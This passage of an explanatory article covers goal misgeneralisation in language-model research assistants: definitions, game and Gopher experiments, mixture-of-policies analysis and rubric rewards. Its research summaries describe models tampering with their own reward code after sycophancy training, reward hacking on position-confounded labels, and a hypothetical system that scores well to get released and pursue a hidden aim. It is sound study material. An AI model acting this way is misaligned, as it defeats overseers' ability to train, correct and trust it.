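# Goal misgeneralisation in language-model research assistants

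## What goal misgeneralisation means for a research assistant

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system keeps its abilities in a new kind of situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. That goal led to the same behaviour as the intended one throughout training, but the two lead to different behaviour in the new situation. In the best-known demonstration, a game-playing agent kept running to the end of a level after researchers moved the coin it was meant to collect. The idea also applies to language models, including the assistants that people use to search the scientific literature, summarise it and plan studies.

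Goal misgeneralisation in a research assistant would look undramatic. The assistant would find real papers, cite them correctly and write clearly, but its report wouldn't help with the reader's question. Such a report can also have other causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the assistant came to behave as it does.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers build a language-model assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a neural network through billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections (its weights) when its predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great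 deal of information, but it only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions of the same sort.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples. For an assistant, these are requests paired with good answers. A model fine-tuned on well-made literature reviews will pick up their form and some of their substance. But it learns only from the finished reviews, which often leave out the reviewer's reasons for keeping one trial and discarding another.

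The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people comparing answers and picking the better one. Human comparisons are slow and costly, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences and do most of the scoring. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. No program can check a literature review this way, so developers may use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output, often against a written rubric. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has its models critique and revise their own answers against a written set of principles during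 training, so that human feedback is not the only guide.

Finally, developers wrap the trained model in software that gives it web search, memory and other tools. A deep research agent is one such system, which searches, reads and writes a cited report over many steps.

None of these scores directly measures whether a report helped someone settle a research question. Finding that out could take months, and developers need thousands of scores, so they score what a person, a reward model or a judge can assess from the answer itself.

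### A definition in terms of behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest definition, which covers any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. It starts from ordinary misgeneralisation. Training searches through a huge family of functions, each of which maps inputs to outputs (for an assistant, requests to answers) and corresponds to one setting of the weights, written θ. A scoring function *s* rates how well each function does on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well but give different outputs on the test data, which stand for the situations the system meets later. The score gives no reason to prefer θ₁ to θ₂, so which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random initial weights. The danger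 grows with distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in training and those in use.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a small example, in which researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was option A. Every label in the training set was correct, but choosing the right answer and choosing option A earned the same score. After training, the models followed the position of the answer.

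Shah and colleagues define *goal* misgeneralisation using two further notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. This tuning could be a better prompt or brief extra training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well in that setting without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

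An earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation covered any agent that acted in a goal-directed way and earned little reward. To sharpen it, Shah and colleagues added the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task. If an assistant leaves out what a statistical table contains because it cannot read the table, that is a capability failure, not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope that someone will improve on it.

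"The assistant's goal is to look thorough" means that, across many requests, the assistant's outputs are the ones that a system built to look thorough would produce. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) draws the same line between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong thing, but its larger argument concerns goals that a network represents internally and plans towards. That is a stronger claim, and much harder to check in a model whose weights are private. A drawback of the behavioural definition is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues accept this, and also that a model may have one set of goals in training and another in use.

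Their definition also leaves open how often training ends at θ₂, establishing only that it could. Many of the published examples come from researchers who set out to produce one, as Shah and colleagues say of their own, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is. The failure doesn't seem to require unusual methods. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that picked up a habit of asking the user needless questions from ten worked examples in its prompt, without any reinforcement learning.

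### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

When a model behaves badly, the usual alternative explanation to goal misgeneralisation is that its developers rewarded the wrong thing. To distinguish the two, Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme of three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, which in the notation above is the scoring function *s*. The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the system does. Reward misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

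*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is a rare published account of what a developer wants from its models. It sets out at length how Anthropic hopes they will behave, and training turns that text into examples and scores. Askell and Carlsmith concede that a model's behaviour might not always match the text, and they describe one way this could happen. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. Askell and Carlsmith worry that the model could learn a much broader disposition to protect itself ahead of meeting the person's needs. They don't call this goal misgeneralisation, and the fault lies partly in the examples and scores, because the rule does harm in some of the training cases. But as in goal misgeneralisation, narrow training carries over into new situations in a way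 nobody intended.

Most cases do not fit this scheme neatly. InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI fine-tuned from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues offer this as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation but do not settle the question. If nearly all the training questions were innocuous, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have fitted the training data equally well. However, OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice too, in which case the fault lay in the training feedback. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters favouring the harmful answer and others not.

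When people supply the scores, it is harder to say what the specification is. It could be "how good the answer is, as far as a careful rater can tell", or it could be "whichever answer the rater picks". The two agree wherever the raters judged well, but they differ on answers that no rater saw. An assistant that later writes reports to impress violates the first specification but satisfies the second. Games with a programmed reward mostly avoid this problem, because anyone can run the program on a new situation and see what reward it gives.

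One workable way to separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation is to look at the ratings people gave and ignore the ones they would have given. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar approach. It uses "specification gaming" for cases where the reward or training data gave the system incentives at odds with its designers' wishes, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the system learned an unintended goal that was consistent with the training data and led to undesired outputs in new situations. The two can also combine. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the models occasionally later tampered with the code that computed their own reward. The feedback rewarded bad behaviour, and the models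 generalised from it to worse behaviour that it had not rewarded. Such mixtures are probably more common than pure cases in commercial assistants.

### The user's objective

The intended goal of a game-playing agent is entirely what its designers want. A research assistant's intended goal also depends on its users, because its developer wants it to serve each user's research objective, which is the question they want answered or the decision they want informed. The intended goal therefore differs from user to user, and users rarely state their objective in full.

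Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background desiderata, which are implicit standards for a good answer that the user might never think to mention. The model should interpret the immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for changes to some code so that its tests stop failing almost certainly wants code that works. If the model can't find a real fix, it should tell the user rather than write code that merely forces the tests to pass. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count needless questions on simple tasks as a fault.

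OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "misaligned goals" among the risks of letting an assistant act for a user. The heading covers an assistant that pursues the wrong objective because it is misaligned, has misunderstood the task or was misled by a third party. In the example given, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The recommended safeguards include clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a later revision, in August 2026, that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to users who include an opinion with their question.

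The broad heading makes sense as a warning to developers, but it is too broad for diagnosis, because a misunderstanding need not involve a wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reserves "misalignment" for harm with intrinsic causes, meaning causes present in the model or its training, and contrasts these with causes in surroundings the model had no information about. If an assistant jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and had no information about the funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment. The paper's more practical example is medicine, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system with access only to the digital records may make bad decisions.

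An assistant that writes an unsuitable review because it didn't know what the review was for has made a mistake from missing information. The same review may be a case of goal misgeneralisation if the assistant knew the purpose. An assistant that lacked the information but could have asked for it falls between these cases. A single failure to ask proves little, but a model trained only on complete requests could have learned from that training to answer immediately, even when a request is incomplete.

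A model can also pursue the wrong goal when it has the information it needs. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to organise Alice's social life. Alice always met friends in restaurants, so "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, Alice asks for a video call. The system understands the request but still argues for the restaurant, even giving her false reassurance about vaccines. A model's goal can come to depend on a feature that never varied during training, here the absence of a pandemic, without anyone noticing, because the dependence shows only when the feature changes.

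### The treatment review

In a research assistant's training, the literature might nearly always agree. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to review whether a treatment works in people over 65. The researcher says that the review will help them decide whether to run a trial, and that they suspect the treatment works. They don't say which outcomes matter most, how large a benefit would be worth having, or how much doubt they could accept.

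Training could have left the assistant with any of four goals. The intended goal is to inform the researcher's decision. The other three are proxy goals, which tend to go along with the intended goal but can diverge from it. They are to gather papers on the topic, to produce a report that looks thorough, and to confirm the researcher's hunch. The evidence might consist of ten large trials that enrolled people over 65 and all found a clear benefit. Or it might consist of three small trials, of which one found a benefit, one found none, and one included only a handful of people over 65.

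| Candidate goal | Output when evidence is plentiful and agrees | Output when evidence is thin and conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the decision | A cited report: the treatment works in over-65s, so a new trial would add little | Says that the three trials don't settle the question, explains why they may disagree, and sets out what a new trial should measure |
| Gather papers on the topic | A cited report: ten trials in over-65s, all showing a benefit | Adds dozens of studies in younger adults, with no view on whether their results carry over |
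| Produce a report that looks thorough | A cited report: full sections on every trial, all showing a benefit | Keeps the full sections and the confident summary, and leaves the conflict to a sentence halfway down |
| Confirm the researcher's hunch | A cited report: the treatment works, as the researcher suspected | Leads with the favourable trial and looks for flaws only in the unfavourable one |

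A reader or a judge would struggle to tell the four assistants apart in the middle column. In the right-hand column, three of the four reports could lead the researcher to treat the question as closed and drop a trial that was worth running.

The example is goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues define it, if three conditions hold. First, developers trained the assistant mostly on questions with settled answers, a natural choice because people and judges can mark reports on them with confidence. The researcher's question, with its three awkward trials, is then a distribution shift. Second, the marks in training were fair, and all four goals would have earned good ones. Third, the assistant can lay out the conflict after a short instruction but doesn't do it unprompted, and it pads its reports with loosely related studies whenever evidence runs short.

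If one of those facts were different, the same report would call for a different diagnosis. If the training set had included thin and conflicting evidence, and graders had preferred the confident reports, the cause would be reward misspecification. If the researcher had never mentioned the trial, the request would have been underspecified, and the assistant might have lacked the information. If the assistant couldn't tell whether a result in younger adults applies to older ones, however plainly anyone asked, it would be a capability failure.

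*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and expects more capable systems to make fewer of them. Ngo and colleagues argue that more capability can make matters worse when a system has a misgeneralised goal. They imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that rates those outcomes. If the predictions improve while the ratings stay biased, the system gets better at reaching the wrong outcome. By the same reasoning, an assistant that tends to produce thorough-looking reports would use better search and better prose to write a more convincing one, and its user would find it harder to notice that the report was based on the three small trials.

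Diagnosing goal misgeneralisation requires facts about training that outsiders can seldom establish. Bengio and colleagues report that developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about training data. Independent researchers can therefore only test the finished assistant by varying their requests. This is probably part of why so few studies of research assistants use the term "goal misgeneralisation". Most of the studies document behaviour that would fit the term but could also have other explanations.

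## Experiments where correct training produced the wrong goal

The first clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came from small video games. Researchers write the reward in a game themselves, so they know it is correct, and they can change one feature of a level without changing the rest. The agents were simple by today's standards, but these experiments are still the cleanest evidence that correct rewards can produce a wrong goal.

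### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorising routes. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

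In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

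An agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would do so. Their agent hit it more often, which suggests the coin had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

The agent could have been trying to move right, to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, or to reach the coin's usual place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the behaviour in the last of these ways. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

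Like many reinforcement-learning systems, the agent had two learned parts, and its behaviour at the wall showed that they had different goals. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the actor chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked when the agent was just short of the wall. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept running.

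The two parts had therefore learned different proxies from the same correct reward. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could give an agent the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. If the same holds for assistants, an assistant could learn the wrong goal even from a reward model that scores its answers perfectly.

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, which made the corner an imperfect proxy for the cheese. They tried larger and larger regions, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

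In a second maze experiment, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, which forced the agent to choose between colour and shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the path to the gem passed through the line. This was misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but good performance if they wanted it to seek anything yellow. The training reward was equally correct for either goal, much as an underspecified request can accurately describe two different reports.

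Keys and Chests comes closest to a research assistant's situation, because the proxy is a useful step towards the intended goal. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good plan. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) pursued the same kinds of proxy in new versions of the cheese and key games.

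Gathering papers, one of the proxies in the treatment review, is similar. It helps when relevant papers are scarce, but on a topic with thousands of them it would fill the report with studies that don't help the reader decide.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to show formally that an agent with the wrong goal is still acting competently. Their test takes a path τ through a small grid and compares *p*_agt(τ), the probability of the path if something with a goal produced it, with *p*_dev(τ), its probability if a fixed set of reflexes did. They tried the test on paths they had constructed of each kind. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered until they reached a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is little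 help with a language model.

### A misleading partner and too many shields

Shah and colleagues came across their most striking game example in an agent from earlier work. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a programmed bot that visited the spheres in the correct order but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone.

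The partner had never been wrong in training, but for the test the researchers replaced it with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and incurring penalties. Over 100 runs with five spheres each, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it could have registered the penalty after the first sphere or two and started exploring for itself.

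This proxy may have been especially easy to learn because a separate part of the training pushed the agent's network to predict where the bot was, even though the agent earned no reward for following it. That training probably made the bot's position convenient for the network to use for navigation.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure, and it did fairly little damage, because an agent that does nothing scores near zero, while the agent that competently followed its partner got a large negative score. Confirming the researcher's hunch, another proxy in the treatment review, would be the same kind of goal as following the partner, except that the assistant would be following the user.

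In Shah and colleagues' gridworld example, a longer episode is enough to reveal the wrong goal. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1, and colliding with a monster gives −1 unless the agent holds a shield. If it does, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield gives no reward. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps.

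Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents are right to concentrate on shields. Later, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, and shields are worthless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting them, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the difference.

No CoinRun training level separated the coin from the end of the level, but the short gridworld episodes did contain evidence about the intended goal. The agents ate some apples and earned points for them, and they never earned points for shields. This evidence had little effect because an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in 25 steps. The 25-step agents ended up somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters about".

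In a comment on the companion post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah recalls that the agents at first ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, until the team made the monsters faster. The partner example needed no such adjustment, so it is better evidence that the failure arises on its own.

An agent can even cause the shift itself by getting better at its task. In another of the gridworlds, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more points, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" called for the same improvements. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. When Shah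 and colleagues changed the rules so that a cleared forest never grew back, the agent never recovered. Continued training after release therefore does not guarantee protection against a misgeneralised goal, since some of the damage may come before the correction.

### Gopher's redundant questions

In the language-model experiment, Shah and colleagues taught a task to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, by few-shot prompting, which means placing worked examples in the prompt and letting the model continue the text. The experiment involves no game or reinforcement learning, and the model's weights don't change. The ten examples in the prompt serve as the training data, so anyone can read all of it.

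The task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt first described a computer system that is excellent at arithmetic, handles expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the result when it knows them all. Ten short dialogues followed, in which a person posed an expression and the computer asked for the missing values one at a time, then gave the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

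Shah and colleagues then gave Gopher new expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns. They generated 100 different prompts for each number of unknowns and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but it still produced a question when there were none. When prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", then gave the answer 8 after the user replied that 6 was 6. For 9 − 8, it produced a question about the value of 8 before correctly answering 1.

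At least three rules fit the ten dialogues: ask about each unknown and then answer, ask exactly two questions and then answer, or ask about the unknowns but always ask at least one question. Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out the second rule, and its behaviour with no unknowns rules out the first, which was the intended one. That leaves the third, which Shah and colleagues give as the misgeneralised goal of querying the user at least once before answering.

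Gopher could do the arithmetic, since it got these sums right as soon as it had asked its question. It did make some capability errors elsewhere in the experiment, such as giving the value of 6 + u as −4 when told that u was −4. The examples were also correct, because in all ten of Gopher's dialogues the computer asked only questions it needed to ask. With InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, by contrast, the raters may have preferred the bad answer.

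The prompt's opening description covered the case of no unknowns, but the ten examples outweighed it. Gopher was built before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions. A developer's written instructions now have much more influence, and nobody would expect a current assistant to ask what 6 is. But the ambiguity in the examples did not depend on Gopher's age, and it can arise whenever all the good conversations used as examples share a feature.

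A clarifying question is helpful when the answer would change what the assistant does next. In the treatment review, it would be helpful to ask which outcomes matter most, because the researcher hadn't said. Suppose every highly rated conversation in an assistant's training began with a question like that. The goals "ask when something is missing" and "begin with a question" would then fit the training equally well. An assistant that had learned the second would question a researcher who had already specified everything, and the developer might see this as conscientious.

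A model could similarly learn other parts of a helpful exchange without learning their purpose. Good reviews usually have a paragraph on limitations because their authors found some. A model trained on such reviews could learn that a review contains such a paragraph, and write one that would suit any review on any subject. Gopher's questions show that ten correct examples are enough to teach a model the form of an exchange more thoroughly than its purpose, though they don't show that this happens in research assistants.

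Rohin Shah's comment also describes a test that was closer to research work but failed to produce a clear case. The team guessed that a language model that had learned to summarise news articles might learn to include facts about the world in every summary, and would then invent some when it summarised essays that contained none. As Shah remembers it, the model did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour was odd and didn't look like the competent pursuit of any goal. Invented facts in a summary are therefore poor evidence of a wrong goal by themselves. The Gopher test worked immediately, and the published examples mostly come from ideas that worked.

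### Which goal wins

Shah and colleagues use a flight-booking example to show that many goals can fit the same training data. A traveller dislikes stops most of all, but also dislikes high prices and night flights. An assistant has to infer these preferences from two past bookings, and both times the traveller took the only non-stop flight. Weights of −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight describe the traveller's real preferences and predict both bookings. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 also predict both bookings. An assistant that learns the second set wrongly treats high prices and night flights as desirable, and next time it books the worst flight available.

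More accurate training labels don't remove this kind of ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The paper proves more generally that a model may learn to simulate whatever mechanism evaluates it, even if that mechanism made no mistakes during training.

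When training doesn't distinguish a proxy from the intended goal, Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy if it is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. In their game, an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care about food and love.

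Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single target, and the other 96 learned one target and then a second. Brown and Young then offered every agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs from a larger set that included a colour and two shapes no agent had met in training. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability that an agent prefers A to B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted on some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although training had not required them to prefer either object in such pairs.

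Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, and a cross mattered more than any other shape. The agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, chose by colour, so a rule of thumb about which feature matters most may not carry over between set-ups, even in simple mazes. Agents kept valuing features of their first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the new features. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Developers also train assistants in stages, so a habit from an early stage might survive later training that neither requires nor penalises it, though the evidence for this comes from mazes.

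### Mixtures of conditional policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a mathematical account of how training might choose among candidates in a language model. They treat the model as a mixture of several fixed ways of responding, or policies:

π_w(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_N π_N(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives y in response to x. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the model uses policy i, so the weights add up to 1. The policies are conditional, meaning that each may behave well on one kind of prompt and badly on another.

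In this simplified picture, reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Each weight depends on an adjustable number called a logit, ηᵢ, through the formula wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), so raising one logit raises that policy's weight at the expense of the others. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, and let R̄ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If training adjusts the logits in the direction that increases R̄ fastest, each logit changes at the rate

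dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

A policy's logit rises if the policy earns more than the current average and falls if it earns less, and it changes faster for policies with larger weights. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this leads to concentration, where every policy whose average reward is below the best eventually loses all its weight. They also prove that it leads to amplification, where if two policies tie for the best reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

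In the treatment review example, suppose an assistant starts with a weight of 0.5 on informing the researcher's decision, 0.3 on looking thorough and 0.2 on gathering papers. On training questions with settled answers, the first two goals each earn an average reward of 0.8 and the third earns 0.6. The average reward of the mixture is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

| Policy | Starting weight | Average reward | Initial rate of change of the logit | Weight after one step of size 1 |
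|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the decision | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.76) = 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Look thorough | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.76) = 0.012 | 0.301 |
| Gather papers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.76) = −0.032 | 0.192 |

Gathering papers loses weight and will eventually disappear. Looking thorough gains a little weight, because it receives above-average reward and no penalty. Informing the decision gains more, but only because it started with more. If their starting weights had been swapped, looking thorough would have gained more under the same fair reward.

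Amplification is less robust than concentration. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how large the lead becomes, so a weaker policy in a tie might keep some weight or lose it all. Concentration also holds under a different update rule, the natural gradient, but they note that the ratio between tied policies then stays at its starting value.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google. The tasks were easy multiple-choice questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers wrote responses for two characters, who each begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on 1,500 of these responses, half from each character, the model answered as each character about half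 the time.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The reward depended on the answer, not the name. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob and eliminated its correct answers under label A. The model still knew the subject, since it could answer the same questions under the other label.

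The pattern held in several variations of the experiment. With a model 27 times the size, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other. In another version, the researchers replaced the labels with two kinds of question, science and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on science questions from 37% to 0%. The researchers also replaced the names with languages, so that one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Rewarding correct answers under label B made the model reason in Chinese under label A too. It did so in 95% of cases, up from 40%, and its accuracy under label A fell from 55% to 11%.

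In the treatment review, the two labels would correspond to settled and contested questions. More training on settled questions wouldn't expose a policy that hides disagreement on contested ones.

The experiments show that correct training can produce the wrong goal, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Barzdukas and colleagues built the mixture themselves, and most of their tests used artificial labels that made the two situations easy to tell apart. They varied the labels, names and tasks one at a time, and found it difficult to vary all three together. Their mathematical analysis treats the policies as fixed, whereas training a real network can change them or create new ones. The choice was also narrower than a developer would face, because no character answered correctly under both labels and training therefore could not select the policy a developer would want.

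### The behavioural selection model

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a clean special case of the behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025 as a way of reasoning about what a trained AI system will be motivated to do. This model treats the system's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns of computation, each of which pushes towards certain actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions score well and weakens the others, so it favours any motivation whose behaviour scores well, whether or not the designers intended that motivation.

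A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes very different motivations that could all produce the best-scoring behaviour. One system might want a high score, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake. Another might have an unrelated long-term aim and score well so that its developers will release it and it can pursue that aim. A third might have no overall aim, only what the post calls a kludge, a bundle of habits that happened to work in training, such as agreeing with the user.

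Developers would see the same behaviour from all three in training, but according to the post, they would probably behave differently afterwards. A capable system whose goal is high scores would look for new ways to get them as its opportunities grew. A system that has only learned a set of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy that training never required. Gopher's needless question looks more like a leftover habit than a plan, and so would most of the faults in the treatment review. That makes deliberate deception less of a worry, but it doesn't make the review more useful to the researcher.

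The post acknowledges gaps in its model. The model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on what it wants, which the post says might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. It also leaves out motivations that might spread between systems during use, as culture spreads between people. And because it ranks motivations by how the resulting behaviour scores, it can't distinguish two that score the same without further assumptions about which one a network learns more readily.

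Training can favour one motivation over another because of a small difference in average score. If the thorough-looking reports in the worked example earned 0.81 on average instead of 0.80, there would be no tie. With enough training, the motivation to inform the decision would lose all its weight, even though it started with more.

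## When the training score rewards the proxy

A gap of 0.01 between two kinds of report can easily arise by accident when a judge scores research answers. Nobody has a formula for a useful literature review, so developers score features that useful reviews tend to have, and some reports have those features without being useful. If such reports outscore better ones, the developers have rewarded the wrong thing. This fault, called reward misspecification, differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct on every training level.

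The user may not be able to tell reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. A model that earned extra points for padding in training may keep padding when a researcher uses it, although nobody is scoring the answer. The habit starts as reward misspecification rather than pure goal misgeneralisation, because padding never matched the intended goal, even in training. The model then wrongly generalises the habit to tasks where padding would have earned nothing.

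### From a rubric to a number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a standard way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, which is positive for something the answer should have and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets *g*ₖ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. The reward is then

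R = [ Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ) ] / Σ |*w*ₖ|

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ adds up those with negative weights, and the sum at the bottom covers them all. An answer earns points for each good feature it has and each bad feature it avoids, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.

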